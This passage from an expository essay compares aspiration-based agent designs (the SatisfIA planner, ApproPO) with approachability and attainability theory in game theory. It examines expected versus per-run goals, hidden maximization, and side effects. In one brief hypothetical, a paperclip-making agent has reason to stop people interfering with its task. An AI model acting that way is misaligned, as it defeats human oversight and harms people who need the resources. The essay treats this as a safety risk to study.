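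Over many weeks, the agent can bring the average to 10 by subtracting the surplus so far from its usual purchase of 8. If the surplus is e, it buys 8 − e, and the new surplus is

e + (8 − e) + y − 10 = y − 2.

The accumulated error therefore never exceeds 2 apples, so the average after T weeks is within 2/T apples of the target, or within 0.1 apples after 20 weeks. Yu and colleagues likewise find that in games whose episodes last several steps, the agent can approach a response-satisfiable set on average over many episodes but cannot expect to reach it in one.

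An unknown model has a similar effect. Suppose the neighbor brings 4 apples with a fixed probability p and none otherwise. An agent that knows p can buy 10 − 4p apples and meet the goal in expectation in the first week. If the agent doesn't know p, no single purchase gives an expected total of 10 for every possible p, and the unknown probability acts like an opponent's mixed action. A wider goal can restore the one-episode guarantee. If the user accepts an expected total of 9 to 11 apples and p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, buying 8 is enough, since the expected total is then between 9.6 and 10.4.

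### Correcting for what happened

Blackwell's player does not need a model of the opponent, or even to see the opponent's actions, because the strategy depends only on the payoffs received so far, as Perchet points out. If the opponent does something unexpected, the average payoff changes, and the player changes the direction in which they steer it.

The planner doesn't react in this way. It passes an aspiration on with what Dima and colleagues call a tracing map, which applies the same mixture weights w₁, …, w_{d+1} to the corners of whichever state s′ comes next. With Vᵢ(s′) for the expected future Total of reference policy i from s′, this gives

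new aspiration in s′ = w₁V₁(s′) + … + w_{d+1}V_{d+1}(s′)

The metrics the agent has just received, f(s, a, s′), affect this formula only through the weights, which the planner derives from expected values under the model's probabilities.

In the earlier example, the model assigns a probability of 1/2 to the neighbor giving 4 apples before the agent goes shopping. With an aspiration of 10 apples, the planner buys an expected 8 whether or not the gift arrives, so the household can expect 12 apples if it arrives and 8 if it doesn't.

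If the neighbor actually brings apples 90 percent of the time, the expected total is 8 + 0.9 · 4 = 11.6. In general, if the true probabilities are P* and the model's are P, one step shifts the expected Total by

Σ over s′ of (P*(s′) − P(s′)) · (f(s, a, s′) + new aspiration in s′).

Here the error is 0.4 · 12 − 0.4 · 8 = 1.6 apples, and nothing later in the episode removes it. The planner repeats it every week, so after 100 weeks the household has received about 160 apples too many. An agent that bought 6 apples after a gift and 10 otherwise would have had exactly 10 every time, whatever the neighbor's habits.

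The errors from different steps can add up. Suppose the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states, and the values in the last bracket lie at most D apart. Each step then shifts the expected Total by at most ε·D. With ε = 0.05 and D = 4, ten steps can bias the expected Total by up to 2 apples. A designer who can estimate ε can allow for this by shrinking the user's aspiration set, by a margin at least as large as the possible bias, before giving it to the planner.

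The fixed weights solve the problem exactly for a user who cares only about the expected Total, provided the model is correct, so the result is only as accurate as the model.

A designer could also add feedback between episodes. An earlier post on the single-metric version, *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, assumes that the agent receives a potentially long sequence of tasks. If these are weekly orders from the same household, the designer could subtract the surplus so far from the next order, which would combine planning within each episode with Blackwell's kind of correction across episodes. This wouldn't help if every order came from a different household, because one family's extra apples don't make up for another family's missing ones.

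### Small average errors and large total errors

An average can be close to its target even when the total is far off. Blackwell's theorem, as MIT OpenCourseWare states it, keeps the average payoff within 2L/√T of the target after T rounds. Multiplying by T gives a bound of 2L√T on the error in the total, which grows with T. With L = 1, the average may be off by 0.02 after 10,000 rounds, and the total by 200. After a million rounds, the bound on the average has fallen to 0.002, but the bound on the total has risen to 2,000.

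A goal such as "an average delay of at most 3 minutes" concerns the average, but a goal such as "no more than 50 pallets in the warehouse" limits the accumulated total. An average daily surplus of 0.02 pallets adds up to 200 pallets after 10,000 days, which exceeds that limit.

Some games allow much better control of the sum, because the player can approach the set at a rate of 1/T, which keeps the total error below a constant. *Approachability, fast and slow* (Perchet and Mannor, 2013) characterizes the rate a player can achieve using properties of the set and the game, with no assumptions about how the opponent behaves. In the example of the household that corrects for its neighbor, the constant is 2 apples.

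The planner's expected Total has no error of this kind, but the actual Total can still be far from it in a long, noisy episode. If each of 10,000 steps independently adds +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected Total is 0 and the standard deviation is 100. This spread also grows like √T, but it comes from chance instead of an opponent. Neither guarantee ensures an accurate sum in every run.

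### Attainability: steering the total

Bauso, Lehrer and colleagues (2015) developed a theory for totals in *Attainability in Repeated Games with Vector Payoffs*. They call a set attainable if there is a deadline T such that, for every tolerance ε, the player has a strategy that keeps the cumulative payoff within ε of the set at all times after T, whatever the opponent does. The same T must work for every ε, though the strategy may depend on ε.

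One of their examples is a distributor with two warehouses. At any moment, the distributor can order up to 5 units for each warehouse or return as many to the factory, and can move up to 5 units between the warehouses. Vendors can take up to 2 units from each warehouse or return up to 3. The payoff is the change in the two stocks, so the cumulative payoff shows how far the stocks have moved from their starting levels. If the distributor only made the average change approach zero, the stocks could still grow like √T over time T and overflow the warehouses.

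For a closed, bounded and convex set Y, Bauso and colleagues prove that the player can attain it if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The zero vector is approachable.
2. For some number δ > 0, the scaled set δY is approachable.

The second condition lets the player reach the target, since keeping the average payoff near δY for a time of 1/δ brings the total close to Y. The first condition lets the player stay there, which requires the total to stop drifting. Approachability has no counterpart to the first condition. For example, a machine that always produces one part a minute has an average output of 1, so that average is approachable. But its total output grows without limit, so no bounded target for the total is attainable. Conversely, the distributor may be able to hold a stock of 500 units without ever having an average inflow of 500.

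The distributor can attain every pair of stock levels. Bauso and colleagues show that all vectors are attainable exactly when the player can guarantee a strictly positive weighted sum in every direction. With weights λ₁ and λ₂ on the two warehouses, the distributor's orders and returns can contribute 5·(|λ₁| + |λ₂|) to that sum, while the vendors can take away at most 3·(|λ₁| + |λ₂|). If the vendors could take 6 units from each warehouse, they could remove 12 units while the distributor brought in at most 10. The combined stock would then keep shrinking, so the distributor couldn't hold the two stocks at any level.

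Unbounded targets are easier, because the total can keep moving in a permitted direction. For example, a bank that must keep its capital above a regulatory minimum can let that capital grow without limit.

These results assume continuous time, in which the player can react after arbitrarily short intervals. They can fail when play happens in separate rounds. Suppose the player adds or subtracts 2 and the opponent adds or subtracts 1. In continuous time, the player can attain a total of zero by correcting in ever shorter blocks. In separate rounds, the total changes by at least 1 each round, so it cannot converge. Similarly, the household can keep the accumulated error within 2 apples forever, but the neighbor can always push it back to 2. Bauso and colleagues leave the conditions for discrete time open.

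Attainability also requires more than a planner needs, since an episode ends and the total doesn't have to stay in the set afterwards. If the number of rounds T is known, a player could steer the average toward Y/T. If that set is approachable, Blackwell's bound leaves an error of up to 2L√T in the final total. An attainable target avoids this error, which grows with T, but the test for attainability is much stricter.

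### A goal met in expectation and missed in every run

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) describe a taxi that serves two neighborhoods, A and B. It starts in A and has time for three moves. It can complete three rides in A, drive to B and complete two rides there, or complete one ride in each. The Totals are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

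Suppose a user's aspiration is an expected Total of at least one ride in each neighborhood. A coin toss between the first two plans has an expected Total of (1.5, 1), so it fulfills the aspiration, yet every day one of the neighborhoods gets no taxi at all. Over a year the plan looks acceptable because each neighborhood gets a taxi on about half the days, but that average doesn't help someone who needs a ride on a day without one.

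Peng and colleagues make the difference precise with a function that scores a Total, such as the product of the two numbers of rides. The coin toss's expected Total scores 1.5 · 1 = 1.5, higher than any other plan's. But the expected score of its actual Total is 0, because one of the two numbers is always zero. Serving both neighborhoods scores 1 by either measure. They conclude that scoring the expected Total makes sense for decisions that repeat but doesn't optimize any particular run.

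Game theorists make a similar distinction between the distance of the expected average from a set and the expected distance of the actual average. If the farmer tosses a coin to choose an orchard or a pasture forever, the first distance is zero but the second is still 1.41. *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (2016) studies the first kind of distance in games where some moves are irreversible. In such games it also matters whether the player knows how long play will last. If all moves are reversible, a player with a strategy for every known length can treat an endless game as a series of games of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time. This doesn't work with irreversible moves, because play can't start afresh after one.

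A planner that cares about actual Totals has to remember what it has already received. Peng and colleagues imagine an agent that has collected (0, 10) and can now add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it considers only the product of future payoffs, it will choose (1, 1), which scores 1 instead of 0. But that choice gives a final Total of (1, 11), with a product of 11, while (10, 0) would give (10, 10), with a product of 100. Their algorithm therefore plans for every combination of state, remaining time and accumulated reward, with the reward rounded to a grid. With 20 values per metric, the grid grows from 8,000 points for three metrics to about 10 trillion for ten.

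### Turning the outcome into a metric

A defender of the planner could argue that the taxi's user left out a metric. The user could add one that equals 1 if at least one neighborhood gets no ride and 0 otherwise, and limit its expected value to 0.05. The coin toss then violates the aspiration because it always leaves one neighborhood without a ride, while serving both neighborhoods fulfills it. This is an event-probability aspiration, which limits the probability of an outcome by limiting the expected value of a metric.

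The same method can limit how far a Total strays from its target. If a metric is the squared difference between the final number of apples and 10, and its expected value is at most 1, then by Chebyshev's inequality the number of apples differs from 10 by less than 2 in at least 75 percent of runs. Dima and colleagues also consider making a low variance part of the goal, but a limit on variance wouldn't be convex. Always buying 0 apples has a variance of zero, and so does always buying 20, but a coin toss between the two has a variance of 100. Fixing the target at 10 in advance avoids this problem.

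This reply answers much of the objection for a designer who can name the bad outcomes, but it leaves several gaps. A limit applies only to events that someone thought to list. It also treats all instances of an event alike, so overspending by EUR 1 counts the same as overspending by EUR 1,000 unless the user adds a metric for the amount.

The limit also gives less protection over repeated episodes. An agent that breaks a parcel with a probability of 1 percent per episode will break at least one in 100 independent episodes with a probability of 63 percent. The limit applies only to the probability calculated at the start of an episode. If the agent has a 2 percent chance of getting into a situation where it breaks the parcel half the time, the overall probability is 1 percent, which the aspiration permits. Once the agent is in that situation, the planner doesn't require it to bring the risk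 back down to 1 percent.

The probability comes from the model. If the true figure is 5 percent instead, the planner gets no feedback within the episode that would reveal the error, and for rare events even a hundred episodes provide little evidence.

### Limits on the running average

A student with a scholarship may have to keep the average grade above some level at the end of every semester, not only in the long run. Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues (2018), in *Approachability with Constraints*, use this example to motivate a stronger kind of approachability. The player's average payoff must converge to a target set A against every opponent, and it must lie in an allowed region D after every round.

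Two conditions are clearly necessary. First, the part of the target that lies in the allowed region D, including the boundaries of both sets, must be approachable. Second, the player must have a safe action, which gives a payoff in D whatever the opponent does, because the average after the first round is just the first payoff. Fournier and colleagues prove that these conditions are also sufficient if D is convex and open (contains none of its boundary).

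The strategy follows an ordinary approachability strategy most of the time, but the player switches to the safe action if the average after t rounds is within 3/t of leaving D. With payoffs of length at most 1, a single round moves the average by at most 2/t, so the average can't leave D in one round from farther inside. Near the edge, the safe payoff moves it back inward. The student would divide time between studying and other activities as usual, and study full time whenever the average came too close to the limit.

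The number of rounds spent on the safe action grows like √t, so its share of all rounds goes to zero. The average still approaches the target at the rate 1/√t, but the constant is larger if the safe action's payoffs are close to the edge of D.

The requirement that D be open matters in practice. Suppose a trader's average profit may be zero but never negative, the safe action earns nothing, and the target requires bets that win or lose EUR 1 with equal probability. The trader has no way to build up a reserve beforehand, so the first such bet has a 50 percent chance of making the average negative. If D isn't convex, the safe action may fail to bring the average back inside D. In some of these games, the player can stay in D with a probability as close to 100 percent as desired, but not with certainty.

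The constraint applies to the running average, so even this stronger theorem allows one disastrous round after a long good record. For example, a student with an average of 8 after 100 semesters can get a 0 in the next one, and the average falls only to 7.92. A planner can limit the probability of such a round by using a metric that records whether one has ever occurred, subject to the gaps described above.

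### When early rounds count more

Blackwell's player can make up for a bad start because early payoffs count for less and less in the average as the game goes on. Discounting limits this, because with a discount factor γ below 1, the first payoff keeps a weight of about 1 − γ however long the game lasts.

*Approachability with Discounting* (Carmona and Sabourian, 2021) shows that a closed convex set is approachable in Blackwell's sense if and only if it is approachable with discounting. A set is approachable with discounting if, for every tolerance ε, a player whose discount factor γ is close enough to 1 can keep the discounted average within ε of the set from some round on, with probability above 1 − ε.

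The amount of patience matters because discounting limits how much chance can average out. In an ordinary average of T payoffs, the squared weights add up to 1/T. In an endless discounted average, they add up to

(1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

which is 1/199 for γ = 0.99 and 1/19 for γ = 0.9. However long the game lasts, a player with γ = 0.9 gets about as much averaging as from 19 equally weighted rounds. For a fixed γ, the error therefore need not go to zero.

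Carmona and Sabourian first show that the discounted average is very likely to be close to its expected value. They then apply the minimax theorem to a one-shot game in which each player chooses a complete strategy for the repeated game. This proves that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct it, so the player gets no steering rule. If one mixed action keeps the expected payoff in the set against every opponent, the player can repeat it. Without an opponent, meeting a goal for the expected discounted total requires no patience, because nothing has to average out.

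### The guarantees side by side

The table compares the methods by what they control, whom they can face and how long they need.

| Method | What it controls | Against whom | Over what horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's strategy | Average payoff, with probability one | Any opponent | The long run, with an error of order 1/√T |
| The method of Yu and colleagues | Average return per episode, with high probability | Any opponent, with unknown transition probabilities | Many episodes |
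| ApproPO | Expected discounted measurements, approximately | No opponent; the environment may be unknown | One episode, after many rounds of training |
| The planner of Dima and colleagues | Expected Total, exactly | No opponent, with known probabilities | One episode |
| The algorithm of Peng and colleagues | Expected score of the actual Total, approximately | No opponent | One episode |
| Attainability | Total payoff, within any chosen tolerance | Any opponent | All times after a fixed deadline, in continuous time |
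| Approachability with constraints | Average payoff, which also stays in an allowed region | Any opponent | Every round for the region, the long run for the target |
| Approachability with discounting | Discounted average, with high probability | Any opponent | The long run, for a sufficiently patient player |

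## Where maximization remains inside these methods

A lottery over extreme plans can fulfill an aspiration even though every episode is extreme. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. The agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the average temperature correct. The post calls this approach "catastrophic for safety".

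SatisfIA, the project behind the planner, rejects maximization as unsafe whenever the objective isn't perfectly aligned with what people want. As the lottery shows, stating the goal as a set doesn't by itself make behavior less extreme. How extreme the behavior is also depends on where an algorithm maximizes and whether the agent carries out the result.

*[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* defines a maximizer as an agent that uses an optimization algorithm to find the action with the highest expected value of some objective function, then takes that action. The definition has to mention the algorithm because any behavior maximizes some function that can be constructed after the fact. The post proposes a ban on maximizing any function of the world's state or history. An agent might still be allowed to optimize a function of its own policy, such as how random its choices are.

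### Scalar problems in Blackwell's strategy and ApproPO

Blackwell's player solves a scalar minimax problem in every round and plays the solution. But the convergence proof uses only the inequality ⟨u, f⟩ ≤ σ(u), so any action that keeps the payoff in the halfspace works, even if another action would push it farther in.

The target determines how much choice this leaves the player. In the diagonal game, only payments of 0 and EUR 1 enforce the halfspaces. If the housemates instead accept average contributions that differ by up to 30 cents, the player can pay anything from 0 to 30 cents after paying too much, and anything from 70 cents to EUR 1 after paying too little. If they accept a difference of up to 50 cents, the player can pay 50 cents every week, regardless of the averages so far.

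When ApproPO uses its best-response oracle, every policy in the final lottery is within ε₀ of the best for some direction. Whichever policy the agent draws, it nearly maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics for the whole episode, unless that policy's direction was zero. For example, at the fruit market of uncertain size, an exact oracle can always return one of three plans: buy nothing, buy as many apples as possible, or buy as many oranges as possible.

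The positive-response oracle can stop at any policy whose reward is at least −ε₀. Miryoosefi and colleagues store a few random policies at the start, and one of these may already meet the threshold. But the best policy also meets it, so the oracle can still return a maximizer.

If the target only just touches the feasible set, the highest possible reward in the direction that separates the two sets is zero, so a policy can meet the threshold of zero only by maximizing that reward.

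### Aspirations at the edge and in the interior

The post on the basic algorithm uses an example to show when a goal forces an agent to maximize. The agent can stay at home, walk to a market, or take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market, it has to buy one or two packs of three apples.

| Plan | Expected number of apples |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 |
| Take the bus, buy one pack | 2 |
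| Walk, buy one pack | 3 |
| Take the bus, buy two packs | 4 |
| Walk, buy two packs | 6 |

An aspiration of 6 apples lies at the edge of the feasible interval, so the agent has to walk and buy two packs, as a maximizer would. An aspiration of 2.5 apples lies in the interior, and the agent can fulfill it in many ways. For example, it can take the bus and, if it arrives in time, buy one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4.

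The minimum probability with which an agent must follow the maximizing plan rises gradually as its aspiration approaches the highest achievable value. Since the second-best plan yields 4 apples, an agent with an aspiration E above 4 has to follow the maximizing plan with a probability of at least (E − 4)/2. This is 50 percent for 5 apples and 85 percent for 5.7.

The geometry is similar with several metrics. If an expected Total e lies on the boundary of the feasible set V, then some nonzero direction u satisfies

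⟨u, e⟩ = max over z in V of ⟨u, z⟩.

Every policy that achieves e therefore maximizes the weighted sum with weights u. If e lies in the interior, the agent could go slightly farther in any direction, so no policy that achieves e maximizes any weighted sum of the metrics, unless all the weights are zero. So an interior aspiration never forces the policy as a whole to maximize such a sum. Individual episodes can still be extreme, because a lottery over extreme plans can also have its expected Total in the interior.

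An aspiration set requires maximization when it contains no interior points of V. For example, an order for at least 20 pieces of fruit at the market of uncertain size meets the feasible triangle only along its outer edge. The agent therefore has to maximize the number of pieces, though it can still choose the mix of apples and oranges.

A user can set an aspiration at the edge of what the agent can achieve without noticing. A limit of EUR 1 apiece leaves some choice if several stalls sell fruit for 80 cents. But if the cheapest fruit in town costs exactly EUR 1, the agent has to minimize its spending. Likewise, a robot that must deliver a parcel with a probability of 99.9 percent has to maximize that probability if 99.9 percent is the highest it can achieve.

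### What the planner maximizes and what it carries out

Dima and colleagues write that their agent never aggregates the metrics into a single value. This is true of the user's goal, but not of the search for reference policies. In that search, the planner gives each action the score

⟨y, z⟩ / |z|,

where y is a direction and z is the difference between the action's expected Total and the part of the goal that remains. It then picks the action with the highest score. An earlier sketch of the planner, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, also starts by picking many linear combinations of the metrics.

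The score depends on the angle between y and z but not on the length of z. For y = (1, 0), a difference of (1, 0) scores 1, while a difference of (10, 1) scores 0.995. A reference policy can therefore be fairly moderate. With a single metric, a designer can also replace the minimizing and maximizing policies with two more moderate ones. This makes corrections milder, but aspirations outside the narrower range become unreachable.

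The planner also optimizes during the episode. It looks for the largest copy of the aspiration set that fits each candidate action, and for the highest possible probability of the free candidate. Both are properties of the agent's own policy and goals, and the proposed ban on maximization seems to permit maximizing those. To calculate the disordering potential, the planner works out which policy would make the future as unpredictable as possible, but it never carries out that policy.

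Corrective actions can bring maximization back when the agent carries them out. The basic single-metric algorithm assigns each action the value in its feasible interval that is closest to the current aspiration. If the aspiration lies outside the interval, this value is an endpoint, and an agent that takes the action behaves like a maximizer or minimizer from then on. For example, an agent with an aspiration of 2.5 apples may stay at home with probability 1/6 and walk to the market with probability 5/6. If it walks, it then aims for 3 apples, the fewest it can buy there.

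Rescaling the aspiration into each action's interval would avoid these endpoints, but the Total would vary more. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. Under the basic algorithm, it buys an apple on the second day only if it didn't buy one on the first. With rescaling, it tosses a coin on both days, so it ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and with two apples another quarter.

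The planner's advantage over a lottery depends on the free candidate. In the earlier example, most purchases are moderate when the free candidate is the crate of 8 apples and 6 oranges, but every purchase is extreme when it is 20 oranges. The guarantee holds in both cases, so any moderation has to come from the rule for choosing candidates.

A rule meant to keep the agent away from the edge of what is feasible can still lead to extreme actions. Suppose a robot has to move 20 boxes in six hours and can carry at most four an hour. Each hour, it picks the load that leaves the number of remaining boxes closest to half of what it could still move in the time left. The robot then works at full capacity for four hours and moves two boxes an hour after that, although it could have finished at a steadier pace by moving three boxes an hour for four hours and four an hour for two.

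Maximization can also enter from outside the planner. Dima and colleagues suggest that a system maximizing an overall objective could assign subtasks as aspiration sets. Such a system may have a reason to place those sets at the edge. An agent with a modest goal might also get another agent to maximize something on its behalf. The project's introductory post acknowledges this problem but leaves it out of scope.

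### Metrics that nobody listed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person cares about, in a world with limited resources. They prove that if optimization settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could trade a little of it for more of an attribute in the objective. *Against proxy* criticizes the condition under which they conclude that this eventually makes the person worse off, and argues that two other conditions describe the failure better.

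The proof relies on an agent that always wants more, so it doesn't apply to interior aspirations. Suppose a robot has 10 liters of water for a garden, and its only metric is the amount it gives the tomatoes. A maximizer gives them all 10 liters and leaves the hedge dry. With an aspiration of 4 liters, the robot has no reason to take the hedge's water for the tomatoes. But it has no reason to water the hedge either, and it would still fulfill the aspiration if it poured the other 6 liters down the drain.

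The main objection to relying on aspiration sets for safety is that two policies with the same expected Totals fulfill the same aspirations, however much they differ in what the metrics leave out. The user can add a metric to protect the hedge, but that metric won't protect anything else.

A goal can also be harmful when it is far from the limit of what the agent can achieve. An agent that could make two trillion paperclips has plenty of slack if it has to make only one trillion. But the task may still use up resources that people need, and the agent may have a reason to stop them from interfering.

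Heitzig and colleagues accept that aspirations don't solve these problems. They think aspirations may be necessary for safety but are not sufficient. In their view, an AI system should also refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and the most powerful systems may need a human jury to approve their plans. They also doubt that choosing at random among adequate policies is safe enough, because the harmful ones may not be rare. The planner therefore needs explicit safety criteria.

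These criteria help only if they detect the harm. Suppose one adequate action in ten is harmful, so a uniformly random choice among them is harmful 10 percent of the time. If the criteria assign a loss of 1 to harmful actions and 0 to all others, and the planner weights each action by exp(−3 · loss), the probability of choosing a harmful action falls to about 0.55 percent. If the criteria miss the harm and assign every action the same loss, that probability stays at 10 percent.

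A maximizer can use the same criteria as penalties, but the designer then has to set an exchange rate between the task and the penalty. If a liter for the hedge is worth half as much as a liter for the tomatoes, the maximizer still gives the tomatoes everything, and if it is worth twice as much, the hedge gets everything. An agent with an aspiration of exactly 4 liters for the tomatoes can give the hedge the remaining 6, whatever positive weight the hedge has. A reward with diminishing returns could produce the same division, but the designer would have to find the right curve. The aspiration makes the criterion easier to use, but someone still has to think of the hedge or find a general criterion that covers it.

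The project argues, but does not prove, that aspirations may be necessary. Its argument assumes that there may be no objective function that is safe to maximize, which it supports by noting that it is hard to agree on human values, write them down and check that a system follows them.

### Evidence on side effects

The proofs cover the geometry of edges and interiors and the planner's expected Totals. They don't show that slack, randomness or the proposed criteria reduce harm. The project's introductory post in spring 2024 described the work as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

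Experiments on set-based agents have measured other things. The planner's simulations counted search rounds, and the comparison of ApproPO with RCPO covered only quantities in at least one version of the target set.

Research on side effects often keeps a maximizer but changes what it maximizes. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) adds a penalty for changes in the agent's ability to achieve a single, randomly generated goal. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* treats low impact as an objective alongside the task and tests several ways of combining the two.

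*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents closer to Simon's idea, since they shift to another objective once they have achieved enough of the first. It also suggests learning the best policies for many thresholds at once, so that a designer can see which threshold makes the agent behave safely and still do its task well enough.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* contains the closest test of slack. The agent may fall short of the best possible performance on its main task by a fixed amount, and it uses this slack to reduce side effects. The method worked in the experiments, but the agent had learned a penalty for the side effects from human feedback or its own exploration. The result therefore supports giving up some performance when the agent can learn what to avoid. It is weaker evidence for combining slack with general criteria such as disordering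 potential.

None of these experiments compares a set-based agent with a maximizer on side effects outside both agents' goals. Such a test could give both agents the same task, record a quantity that neither measures, and move the aspiration step by step from the edge into the interior. Adding a lottery over the reference policies and a planner without safety criteria would help separate the effects of the slack, the mixing of actions and the safety criteria.
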